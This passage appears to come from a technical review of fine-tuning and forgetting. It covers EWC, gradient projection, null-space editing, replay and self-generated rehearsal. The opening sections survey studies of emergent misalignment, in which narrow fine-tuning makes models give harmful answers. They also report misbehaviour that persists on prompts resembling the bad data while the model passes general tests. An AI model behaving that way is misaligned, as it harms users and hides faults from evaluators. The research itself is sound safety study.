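Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that whether a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers depends heavily on the question. They took 822 real user prompts that could plausibly get a harmful answer and measured how far each lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches on an evil persona, which should show up on almost any question that allows an evil answer.

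The relation is probably weaker for single prompts than the reported −0.73, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to say something harmful. Distance also did not predict the effect of adding random tokens to a prompt, although this could change the answers a lot.

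The form of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, and misalignment fell by half on average. Rewriting advice as code would be expected to reduce misalignment, because it makes the data less like the test questions. It is odd that rewriting code as advice also reduced it, because that should have made the data more like the test questions.

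They also questioned whether there is one shared feature. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the internal misalignment directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing a medical-advice model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

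Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a change of persona, partly because models prompted to act evil show no consistent relation between distance and harmfulness. That conclusion seems too strong. A system prompt applies to every question, while fine-tuning might strengthen the same persona mostly in contexts like those in the training data. Their results do count against a single switch that works the same way after any bad data. But the results don't favour the accidental reading, because Li and colleagues also regard the effect as generalisation from the data. They disagree with Wang and colleagues about what the training data and the changed answers have in common.

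### Both effects in the same training run

Some of Nadaf's measurements suggest that fine-tuning causes a general disturbance as well as a more specific change. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would affect the log-probability of malicious answers relative to good ones. Insecure code shifted this balance towards malicious answers slightly more than the same code with an educational purpose did, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they had in common. By a measure that ignores the size of the update, harmless chat shifted the balance in the same direction more strongly than insecure code did.

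The pattern was similar after full training. A mixture of bad data from four subjects raised the log-probability of malicious answers by 128 on Nadaf's test, and a harmless mixture of the same size raised it by 115, so most of the increase did not depend on bad content. The model trained on bad data gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the model trained on harmless data. Most of the rise in log-probability therefore did not show up in the models' answers, and an engineer who looked only at log-probabilities would wrongly conclude that almost any fine-tuning makes a model malicious.

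Nadaf proposed a further test of whether the model treats bad data as evidence about the kind of speaker it is imitating. If it does, the same amount of data should have more effect when it covers more subjects, because a speaker who is wrong about four subjects is more likely to be generally malicious. If the changes are instead a by-product of training on each subject, spreading the data across subjects should not increase the effect. The results were inconclusive. Covering four subjects raised the log-probability of malicious answers by more than the separate effects would explain, but the result reversed when Nadaf measured it relative to good answers. Misaligned answers were more common with four subjects than with one (26.9% against 15.4%), but the difference could have been due to chance.

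### Whether good data reverse the change

Wang and colleagues found that training on correct health advice nearly repaired a model damaged by training on insecure code. After 35 training steps, only 0.5% of the model's answers were misaligned. About 120 examples of secure code brought the rate down to 0.1%. The accidental reading gives no reason to expect health advice to have this effect. The result supports the idea of a shared feature that training can weaken as easily as strengthen.

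The repair was less complete than it looks from those numbers. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so good data from another subject seem to suppress the spread without fully removing what the model had learned. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example, a single response from one model, in which retraining on harmless data lowered the misalignment score only from 95 to 55.

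Some of the misbehaviour may also survive without showing up in general tests. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and others diluted the bad data with good data, or fine-tuned the model on harmless data afterwards. The models then passed general tests of misalignment, but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original bad data. After a repair of this kind, an engineer should therefore test the model on prompts that resemble the bad data, even if it answers ordinary questions well.

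## Restricting updates with penalties and projections

Retraining on good data and editing the weights repair damage, so an engineer can use them only after noticing it. An engineer can also restrict the new training in advance to protect whatever the old behaviour depends on. A penalty does this by increasing the loss when certain parameters change, and a projection does it by removing certain directions from every update. Both require the engineer to measure beforehand what the old behaviour depends on.

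### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. An engineer with all the old data could train on the sum of the old and new losses. EWC replaces the old loss with an approximation that needs only two stored numbers per parameter.

Let θ\* be the parameters at the end of the old training, and Δ = θ − θ\* the movement since then. Near θ\*, the old loss is roughly

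L_old(θ) ≈ L_old(θ\*) + g · Δ + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij Δ_i Δ_j

Here g is the gradient of the old loss at θ\*, and H_ij is the rate at which the slope for parameter i changes as parameter j moves. L_old(θ\*) is a constant, so it doesn't affect training. If the old training converged, g is close to zero. That leaves H, which has a billion billion entries for a network with a billion parameters. EWC keeps only the entries with i = j and estimates each of them by a number F_i, the Fisher weight. The new training then minimises

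L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ\*_i)²

where λ sets how much the old task matters. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each parameter back to its old value, with a stiffer spring for parameters with larger Fisher weights.

The Fisher weight measures how strongly the network's probabilities respond to one parameter:

F_i = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²

The average runs over old inputs x and, for each input, over answers y drawn from the network's own probabilities. Computing F_i requires only first derivatives, and near a good minimum F_i approximates H_ii. For a network trained with squared error, F_i is, up to a constant, the average squared rate at which the old outputs change with parameter i.

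The whole procedure is short:

1. Train on the old task and save the parameters θ\*.
2. Run old examples through the network and compute F_i for every parameter.
3. Train on the new task with the penalty added to the loss.
4. Before a further task, compute Fisher weights for the task just learned, and either add a second penalty or merge the two.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the image pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Without a penalty, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty equally strong for every weight preserved more of its performance on the first task but stopped it from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned a long series of these tasks with only a modest increase in its error rate.

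They also trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, returning to each several times. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Without EWC, the total over the ten games stayed below 1. With EWC, the network learned to play several games but didn't match ten separate networks.

To find out why, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise that mostly spared weights with large Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher values do reflect importance to some extent. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher values, did as much harm as the noise that mostly spared the important weights. EWC therefore treats some weights as unimportant when they do matter. The earlier example f_E = (a − 0.2)² shows one way this can happen. Its gradient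 is zero at the start, so the Fisher weight of a is zero, yet f_E still changes once a moves.

### How researchers compute the Fisher weights

van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, points out that the original paper didn't explain how to compute the Fisher weights, and compares five methods in common use. The exact method computes a gradient for every possible answer to every old input, which is expensive for a classifier with many classes and hopeless for a language model with tens of thousands of tokens. The cheaper methods use a subset of the inputs, draw one answer per input from the network's probabilities, or use only the correct answer. The last of these gives what statisticians call the empirical Fisher.

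As a further shortcut, many programs square the combined gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's gradient. If a parameter has a gradient of 3 on one example and −3 on another, the separate squares average 9, but the square of the sum is zero, so the shortcut gives zero importance to a parameter that matters to both examples.

The empirical Fisher can also be far too small. If a network choosing between two answers gives the correct one a probability of 0.999, the exact Fisher value for its logit is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. The empirical Fisher uses only the correct answer and gives 0.001², which is about a thousand times smaller. Over many examples the two would agree if the network were wrong as often as its probabilities imply, but a network that has fitted all its training data is hardly ever wrong on that data.

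van de Ven tested the methods on Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR-10, in both cases telling the network which task each input belonged to. On the digits, every method reached about 99% accuracy, compared with 85.4% without EWC. On the photographs, the exact method reached 84.9%, the same method on only 500 old examples 84.6%, and the other three between 83.3% and 83.8%, compared with 69.5% without EWC. It's better to compute the Fisher weights properly on few examples than badly on many.

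These results use the best λ for each method. On the digits, the batch shortcut needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact method did, so an engineer can't simply copy λ from another paper. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for the Atari games, while *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) used 0.5 for its EWC baseline.

### What protection does to the two-parameter example

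In the two-parameter example from earlier, the outputs are f_A = a + b, f_B = a and f_C = 1 − b, and training has to raise f_A from 0.3 to 1.3. With squared error, the Fisher weights for B are 1 on a and 0 on b, so EWC for B alone penalises movement in a but not in b. For B and C together, both weights are 1. The table shows where training ends.

| Protection | a | b | f_A | f_B | f_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
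| Before training | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| None | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B only, any λ above 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| B and C, λ = 1 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| B and C, λ = 8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| B and C, λ without limit | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Protecting B keeps f_B unchanged, where it would otherwise rise by 0.5. But b then has to make the whole change alone, so f_C falls by 1.0 instead of 0.5. An engineer who measured only the new task and B would see a perfect result on the new task and no forgetting on B, and would miss that the damage to C had doubled. Protecting both B and C makes the target unreachable, and λ only sets how the error is divided between the new task and the old ones.

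Something similar should happen in larger networks. At least in the linear case, plain gradient descent ends at the setting nearest its starting point that fits the new data, so a restriction that still lets the network fit the same data makes the parameters move at least as far. Here the squared distance rises from 0.5 to 1. If the gradient of an unmeasured output points in a random direction, the output's expected squared change is proportional to that squared distance. Protection probably helps behaviours that resemble the protected ones, but it can leave others worse off than no protection would.

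### Scoring importance during training

In *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) proposed a variant that uses the same kind of penalty but scores each parameter while the network learns the old task. At every step, the program multiplies the parameter's gradient by its movement, which gives the parameter's share of the fall in the loss. Let ω_i be the total of these shares and d_i the parameter's net movement. Its importance is

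Ω_i = ω_i / (d_i² + ξ)

where ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a parameter moved by 2 and accounted for a fall of 0.8, its importance is about 0.2. If another moved by only 0.5 and accounted for a fall of 0.4, its importance is about 1.6, because a small change in it made a large difference.

Unlike EWC, synaptic intelligence doesn't need a separate pass over the old data. But it has to record its scores during the old training, and a downloaded language model normally comes without them. It also gives a score of zero to a parameter that never moved, even if the parameter's starting value was essential. Zenke and colleagues note that noise from training on small batches tends to inflate the scores, so the penalty usually has to be weaker than the theory suggests.

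### Projecting the update

A penalty trades old performance against new performance. A projection instead forbids certain directions. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which Wang lists among the standard remedies for forgetting, stores the output gradients of old examples. It turns them into perpendicular directions u_1, u_2 and so on, each of length 1, and removes those directions from every new gradient g:

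g′ = g − Σ_i (g · u_i) u_i

The projected gradient is orthogonal to every stored gradient, so by the first-order rule a small step leaves the stored examples' outputs unchanged. In the two-parameter example, the new gradient points along (1, 1) and B's output gradient is (1, 0). The projection leaves (0, 1), so training changes only b and ends at the same point as EWC for B. If C's gradient is also stored, the projected gradient is zero and training stops.

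Each stored gradient contains one number per network parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, one gradient takes about 4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and a thousand take about 4 terabytes.

Gradient projection memory (GPM) saves space by working one layer at a time. A change ΔW to a layer's weight matrix W leaves the result for activations a alone whenever ΔW a = 0. GPM collects the activations that old inputs produce at each layer, finds the few directions that account for most of their squared size, and stores those as the columns of a matrix M. If G is the new gradient of W, the permitted part is

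G′ = G − G M Mᵀ

For a layer with 4,096 inputs, M holds at most 4,096 directions, or about 17 million numbers, however many old examples there are.

The same limit means that free directions run out. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs, and each task needs 30 new directions to cover 95% of its activations. After three tasks, only ten directions are free for the fourth, and once those are used, the layer stops learning. Storing fewer directions per task leaves more room, but updates along the omitted directions can then change the old outputs. Similar tasks fill the memory more slowly because they share directions, but for the same reason most of the changes a new, similar task needs are already blocked.

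Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, which can undo a projection applied beforehand. Suppose an old output has gradient (2, 1), and the new gradient is (3, −1). The projection gives (1, −2), which is orthogonal to (2, 1). But Adam's first step moves both parameters by nearly the same distance, along (1, −1), which is not orthogonal to (2, 1). An engineer should therefore project the finished step, after the optimiser has rescaled it and added any weight decay. Even then, the stored gradients were computed at the old parameters and become less accurate as a deep network's parameters change.

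EWC, OGD and GPM resist changes to an old behaviour whether they would help or harm it. If the correct answer for B had been 0.7, plain training on A would have corrected the network's answer, and OGD would have kept it wrong. Gradient episodic memory, from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, avoids this by storing old examples and comparing the direction of their loss gradient with that of the new example. It changes the update only if the two gradients conflict, and then uses the nearest update that doesn't conflict with the old examples' gradient.

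### Null-space editing

AlphaEdit (2025) applies the idea behind GPM to the editing of facts. As in ROME and MEMIT, a matrix W in an MLP layer turns a subject's key into a value. The editor collects keys from text whose facts should stay as they are, and finds the directions those keys use. The remaining directions form the null space, and a matrix P projects onto it. Every edit takes the form ΔW P. For an old key k₀, P k₀ is zero, so

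(W + ΔW P) k₀ = W k₀

The old value survives exactly, and by the same argument it would survive any number of such edits. For a single new fact with key k\* and value v\*, the smallest change of this form is

(v\* − W k\*) (P k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀ P k\*)

ROME reduces the weight of common directions without excluding them, so in the earlier example the key (1, 0), which lies along the direction ordinary keys use most, still received 1% of the change. Fully protecting that direction reduces this to zero, which makes little difference for one edit but could matter over thousands.

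The guarantee depends on a null space that may not exist. In that example, ordinary keys also used the second direction a little, and keys from a large body of text will probably use every direction to some extent. The editor then has to choose a cut-off and treat rarely used directions as unused. Edits concentrate in those directions, so facts about obscure subjects, whose keys may lie largely there, are probably the most at risk of being changed.

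A new fact can also have a key that lies mostly in protected directions. Suppose k\* = (1, 0.1) and the first direction is protected. The edit can use only the 0.1 component, so the weight change must be ten times as large to produce the right value, and the output for the unprotected key (0, 1) changes by ten times the amount intended for k\*. With ROME, it would change by five times that amount. As in the two-parameter example, fully protecting one output increases the damage to another.

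If an editor spreads an edit over several layers, as MEMIT does, changing one layer alters the keys that reach the next, but the stored directions still describe the model before the edit. The new fact also needs protection from later edits, so its key must be added to the protected set, which uses up another direction.

### EWC with a shared output layer

Hidekel and Raviv compared several kinds of protection against forgetting in the class-incremental setting. Their networks learned five pairs of classes in turn, with one output layer for all ten classes. The table gives forgetting in percentage points.

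| Protection | Split-MNIST: final accuracy | Split-MNIST: forgetting | Split-CIFAR-10: final accuracy | Split-CIFAR-10: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 99.6 | 17.5% | 85.8 |
| EWC | 19.8% | 99.5 | 18.7% | 88.7 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 22.2% | 96.4 | 17.8% | 85.5 |
| Distillation | 80.3% | 23.9 | 29.0% | 77.4 |
| Penalty on vulnerable output directions | 77.9% | 11.3 | 32.0% | 51.6 |

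A network that got only the last of five pairs right would have an accuracy of 20%, so EWC was essentially no help here. Distillation, which trains a network to keep its earlier outputs, did much better.

The penalty on vulnerable output directions is Hidekel and Raviv's own method, based on their finding that most drift in old outputs lies in a few patterns. After each task, they save a few old inputs and the network's outputs on them, compute the kernel table among those inputs, and find its k largest eigenmodes u_1 to u_k. During later training, they add

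(μ/k) Σ_j (u_j · [f_old(θ) − f_old(θ\*)])²

to the loss, where μ sets the strength. The old outputs can still change freely in any pattern perpendicular to these. On Split-MNIST, five tasks of training with this penalty reduced drift in the protected patterns from 305 to 2, while drift in the others stayed about the same (147 compared with 143).

This method forgot less than distillation on both datasets, but its final accuracy on the digits was slightly lower, so it must have learned the new digits less well. Its advantage also depended on how many old inputs Hidekel and Raviv saved. With 20 inputs and 50 protected patterns, it reached 71.8% on Split-MNIST, compared with 67.1% for distillation. With 200 inputs, it reached 88.3%, compared with 92.4% for distillation.

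The comparison with EWC isn't entirely even, because both successful methods keep old inputs during the new training and EWC doesn't. Access to old inputs can't fully explain their success, though, since mixing old examples into the new data still left 53.3 points of forgetting on the digits.

### Why accurate Fisher weights weren't enough

Hidekel and Raviv first checked whether EWC was protecting the wrong parameters and found that it was not. The Fisher weights ranked the parameters almost exactly as their contribution to the vulnerable patterns did, with a rank correlation of 0.996. But EWC roughly halved the drift in old outputs for all patterns, giving the vulnerable ones no extra protection. They conclude that the problem is the form of the penalty, which treats each parameter's movement separately.

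Suppose, for example, that an old output is the sum of 1,000 parameters, and training raises each of them by a small amount d. The output changes by 1,000d, so its squared change is 1,000,000d². EWC adds a penalty of d² for each parameter, for a total of 1,000d², which is a thousand times too small. If training instead raises half the parameters by d and lowers the other half by d, the output doesn't change, but EWC's penalty is still 1,000d². The missing entries of H would distinguish these two changes. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes keeping a single direction across all the parameters, instead of a separate entry for each, in diffusion models, whose gradients suit this approximation.

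With a softmax output, the quadratic approximation can also greatly underestimate how much learning a new digit raises the old loss. After training on the old digits alone, the network gives a new digit a tiny probability on old images, say 0.001. The Fisher value for that digit's logit is also about 0.001. If training on the new digit raises this logit by 8 on an old image, the approximation predicts a rise in the old loss of ½ × 0.001 × 8², or 0.03. The actual rise is 1.38, because the new digit's probability goes from 0.1% to 75%. EWC therefore gives almost no protection against the change that makes the network label old images as new digits. Hidekel and Raviv's correlation covers all the parameters together, so it doesn't show how much this underestimate contributed in their network.

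Hidekel and Raviv trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, and their results fit this account. The table gives those on images of the old digits, with and without protection.

| Protection | Correct, all ten digits allowed | Labelled as a new digit | Correct, only old digits allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 29.8% |
| EWC | 1.3% | 98.7% | 84.4% |
| Penalty on vulnerable output directions | 93.5% | 0% | 93.5% |

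With EWC, the network could still tell the old digits apart quite well, but the logits for the new digits were higher than all those for the old ones. So EWC preserved an ability that the usual score doesn't show.

Hidekel and Raviv say that projection methods fail in this setting for the same reason. On photographs in 100 classes, with a frozen network and a trainable output layer, GPM reached about 10% accuracy, the same as EWC, compared with 39.9% for their own penalty and 39.8% for distillation. They attribute this to GPM protecting directions in parameter space instead of output directions. That explanation seems incomplete, because when only a linear output layer changes, an update orthogonal to the features of an old image can't alter any of its outputs. Fully protecting the old images in parameter space would therefore protect their outputs too. The failure must have involved directions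 that GPM didn't store, or the way Hidekel and Raviv applied it. They say that OGD also fails but give no figures for it.

### Where EWC helps

EWC works much better when the network doesn't have to choose between old and new classes. Hidekel and Raviv repeated their comparison with a separate output layer for each pair of classes. On the digits, EWC reached 98.4% accuracy and the unprotected network 92.2%. On the photographs, EWC reached 88.4% with 1.2 points of forgetting, while the unprotected network reached 79.2% with 16.7 points. Distillation was slightly more accurate on the photographs (89.2%) but forgot more (4.6 points), and the penalty on output directions did worse than both. Van de Ven's gains came from the same kind of test.

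EWC seems to fail when tasks share an output layer and the old answers never occur in the new data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' shuffled-digit tasks shared an output layer, but every task used all ten answers. A language model trained on a narrow dataset has a similar problem with the many tokens that dataset lacks. A simpler restriction may work better there, such as the larger ε that Han and colleagues used for the output layer.

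### Results in language models

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied EWC to all two billion parameters of a Gemma2 model while training it on Lithuanian web text. They didn't have Google's original training data, so they computed the Fisher weights from MMLU, a collection of academic test questions. They tried penalty strengths from 0 to 10¹² and tested the model on seven benchmarks in English and Lithuanian.

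Without EWC, accuracy fell considerably, and the model lost much of its ability to solve school mathematics problems. With a suitable penalty, it did better on all seven English benchmarks, and a penalty strength λ above 10⁶ preserved its mathematical ability. Above about 10¹¹, the model hardly changed, so it stopped learning as well as forgetting. The protection extended beyond the questions used to measure it, at least to other tests of knowledge and reasoning, which is encouraging for engineers who can't get the original data. But MMLU covers 57 subjects, and a narrower set of questions might not work as well.

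EWC also improved the results on five of the seven Lithuanian benchmarks. This may be mainly because the training without EWC went badly, often leaving the model below its starting accuracy even in Lithuanian. Šliogeris and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI software, tested one model on one new task and didn't compare EWC with other methods. A lower learning rate might have prevented some of the same damage.

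Longer sequences are harder. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, used LoRA to train a four-billion-parameter model on 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another. The test had three versions, which used random strings of symbols, invented facts and real facts. After plain training, the model answered 1.2% of all the questions on average. The best single method of protection raised this to 8.1%, and a combination of four methods raised it to 34.9%.

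To estimate what each method contributed, Zhang and colleagues trained the model with all 16 combinations. Adding the synaptic intelligence penalty raised the final score by an average of 5.8 points on invented facts and 6.3 on real ones, but by only 0.3 on random symbols, too little to distinguish from chance. Replay helped more on every dataset, adding between 9.5 and 19.3 points.

On the random symbols, synaptic intelligence worked less well when combined with merged LoRA, which adds each task's changes to the main weights and starts the next task with fresh low-rank matrices. A parameter penalty assumes that each parameter keeps its role, but here the importance scores stay attached to the same rows and columns while the numbers there are replaced by new ones with a different role.

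Zhang and colleagues also tested two methods that steer new updates away from old ones. The first, adapted from OSRM, stores an average activation vector for each old task and starts each new LoRA matrix in the directions where those averages have the smallest components. It lowered the final score on all three datasets. This is weak evidence against projection, because the method sets only the starting directions, which training can then change, and a single average is a poor summary of a task with 100 different questions. The second method, O-LoRA, penalises overlap with the input directions of earlier LoRA matrices throughout training. Replacing merged LoRA with O-LoRA in the best combinations changed the final score only slightly.

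The model lost a good deal of its general ability in mathematics and factual knowledge under every method, including those that best preserved performance on the 100 tasks. Synaptic intelligence calculated its importance scores from those tasks and not from the model's original training, so the scores contained no information about which weights arithmetic depended on. After training on the invented and the real facts, O-LoRA preserved substantially more general ability than merged LoRA, although it didn't use measurements of that ability either.

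## Replaying old data and training on the model's own outputs

Penalties and projections rely on measurements taken before the new training starts. Replay mixes old examples, or substitutes for them, into the new training data, so error on the old task is measured throughout training.

In the two-parameter example, f_A = a + b has to rise from 0.3 to 1.3, while f_B = a should stay at 0.2. Suppose every step now also trains on B with its correct answer.

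| Step | f_A | f_B | f_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After full training | 1.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The first step is the same as without replay, because B has no error yet and so contributes no gradient. After that step B has an error of 0.2, and its gradient starts to pull a back down. f_B peaks at the third step and then returns to 0.2, while b replaces a in raising f_A. Replay therefore mostly corrects drift after it occurs rather than preventing it.

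Unlike EWC's correction, replay's grows with the actual damage. In the earlier example, a new digit's probability on an old image rises from 0.1% to 75%. Replaying that image pushes the digit's logit down with a gradient of 0.75, while EWC's quadratic approximation gives a pull of 0.001 × 8 = 0.008, about ninety times weaker.

Replay does not protect C here, because none of the replayed examples exercise it. C ends at −0.10, as it did when EWC protected only B. A replayed example helps another behaviour only if the two depend on the parameters in similar ways. This may be why Zhang and colleagues' model lost general ability in mathematics even when its training replayed the question sets it had learned earlier.

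### Rehearsal and pseudo-rehearsal

Psychologists called the replay of stored examples rehearsal. It worked, but it was a poor model of human memory, since people remember old events without living through them again. In 1995 Robins proposed pseudo-rehearsal, which needs no stored examples. Ans and Rousset (2000), in *Neural networks with a self-refreshing memory*, describe the procedure:

1. Train the network on the first set of items.
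2. Feed it random inputs and record its output for each.
3. Train it on the second set together with these recorded pairs.
4. Before a third set, record new pairs, which now reflect both earlier sets.

The recorded outputs are samples of the function the network computes, not correct answers, so training on them resists changes to that function around the random inputs. Robins found that this significantly reduced forgetting.

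But random inputs may be nothing like the real ones. Ans and Rousset therefore trained their network to reproduce its input as well as give an answer. They fed each reproduction back in as the next input, five times, which moved the input towards patterns the network had learned. A second network held the old knowledge and supplied the pairs while the first learned new items. In their earlier work, forgetting had stayed high with a single pass but fallen sharply with repeated passes.

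They tested the design on 916 addition problems in decimal, followed by 229 in base 8, where 7 + 46 = 53 becomes 07 + 56 = 65. Training on just one generated pair after each new problem greatly reduced forgetting. But the inputs had only 14 binary digits, so about one random input in 18 would have matched an old problem even without the repeated passes. Random pixels almost never form a photograph, so pseudo-rehearsal in larger networks needs some source of realistic inputs.

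### Gradient episodic memory and learning without forgetting

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory uses stored examples to limit the update instead of adding to it. Let g be the gradient of the new loss and g_k the gradient of the loss on the stored examples of old task k. The method replaces g with the nearest vector g′ for which

g′ · g_k ≥ 0 for every old task k

A small step against g′ then raises none of the old losses, to first order. If there is one old task and its gradient g_old conflicts with g, the solution is

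g′ = g − [(g · g_old) / (g_old · g_old)] g_old

In the two-parameter example, B's loss has no gradient at the start, so the method doesn't restrict the first step, which takes f_B to 0.4. The new task's gradient is now (−0.6, −0.6) and B's is (0.2, 0). These conflict, so the method removes the movement in a. Training ends at a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, with f_B still at 0.4. In this basic form, the method stops an old loss from rising further but, unlike replay, doesn't bring it back down. It also has to compute a gradient for every old task at every step.

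Learning without forgetting, a method by Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem, needs no old examples. Before the new training, the engineer runs the new inputs through the network and records its outputs for the old task. The engineer then trains the network to give the right answers for the new task while still producing the recorded outputs for the old one. For example, a network that used to sort cats from dogs might score a photograph of a bird as 70% dog. That score is useless as an answer, but keeping it steady limits how much training on bird photographs changes the way the network sorts cats from dogs. The protection should weaken as the new inputs become less like the old ones.

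Like EWC and OGD, distillation of this kind preserves the old network's mistakes too, whereas replay with correct answers can fix them.

In a language model, the old and new tasks usually share one vocabulary, so the engineer wants the model's predictions on the new text to change. Han and colleagues tried keeping Qwen's predictions close to the original model's while it learned Korean, without using any old data. This reduced forgetting only by making the model learn less Korean.

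### How much old text to replay, and when

Han and colleagues found that including even 1% old text in the training data reduced forgetting by 27.7% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 38.4% on OLMo-2-1B. The old text came to about 400,000 tokens in the Qwen run and 600,000 in the OLMo run. Also using the larger ε for the output layer raised the reductions to 79.8% for Qwen and 74.4% for OLMo.

If the amount of new text stays the same, 1% replay adds about 1% to the training tokens, while 50% replay doubles them. So 1% replay takes little extra compute, but most of the forgetting remained with 1% replay alone.

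In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when to replay old data. Ebbinghaus found that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly, which suggests reviewing new material at growing intervals, such as after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days. Feng and colleagues measure a model's "days" by how far its parameters have travelled. One day is the distance covered in the first 24 training steps on a new task. If the steps stay the same size, replay comes at steps 24, 48, 96, 168 and 360. If they halve in size after the first day, the second replay comes at step 72.

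They trained Qwen3-0.6B with LoRA on three series of language tasks and kept 20 of each task's 1,000 examples (2%). The table gives average scores over all tasks at the end of training.

| Method | 5 classification tasks | 15 mixed tasks | 15 generation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 47.2 | 36.0 | 8.2 |
| Replay at fixed intervals | 65.1 | 64.5 | 34.7 |
| VBM, also inspired by the forgetting curve | 71.5 | 68.1 | 41.3 |
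| FOREVER | 72.9 | 69.4 | 42.1 |
| All tasks together | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 |

Replay at fixed intervals closed 59 to 68% of the gap between no protection and training on everything together, and FOREVER closed 80 to 85%. The improvement can't all be attributed to better timing, because FOREVER also penalises movement away from the previous task's parameters during replay, more strongly when the model is changing fast. Its lead over VBM is only about a point. The more important result may be how much ordinary replay achieves with so few stored examples.

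### Text the model writes itself

Many developers publish a model's weights without its training data, so engineers often can't replay that data. Marek and colleagues instead used the model to generate text for replay. A language model generates text much like the text it learned from, so pseudo-rehearsal can now use realistic inputs, which it used to lack.

They first trained a model with two million parameters on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000, in that order. Without replay, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. When they sampled old problems from a frozen copy of the model before each task and mixed them into the new training data, it forgot nothing. They then fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text. Mixing in text the model had generated itself reduced forgetting about as much as mixing in real text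 from its original training.

How a model trains on replayed text also matters. Suppose the original model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 60, 30 and 10%, and the replayed text contains the second. The target for ordinary next-token training is 100% on that token, so the gap between the model's probabilities and the target is (0.6, −0.7, 0.1). Training therefore changes the model even if it has forgotten nothing. Over many samples from the original model these updates average out to zero, but each one adds noise. Marek and colleagues instead penalised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's. The gap is then the new probabilities minus the original ones, which is zero until the probabilities change.

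The difference was much larger when the replayed text didn't come from the model's original training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose training data isn't public, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They replayed either training data from another model, OLMo 3, or text that Llama generated when given only the start-of-document marker. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with both. Next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because it taught the model another new distribution.

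Most of these experiments paired each batch of new text with a batch of replayed text, which roughly doubles the text processed per step. The KL penalty also requires the original model's predictions. But replay let the models train at high learning rates without the usual damage, so they needed fewer steps.

Self-generated text covers common behaviour better than rare behaviour. Something that appears in one document in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 samples. Llama's samples also resembled articles, stories and code instead of conversations, and Marek and colleagues measured forgetting with tests of science and general knowledge. So it is still unclear whether such samples would preserve a chat model's refusals of dangerous requests.

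### Reinforcement learning and the divergence predictor

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, but it uses them to teach the new task, whereas self-generated replay uses them to protect old behaviour. It scores the model's answers and makes the better ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to reproduce answers from people or another model. Researchers call training on the current model's own outputs on-policy.

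In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning reward depended only on success, with no penalty for departing from the original model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new and old tasks. As performance on the new task improved, performance on old tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

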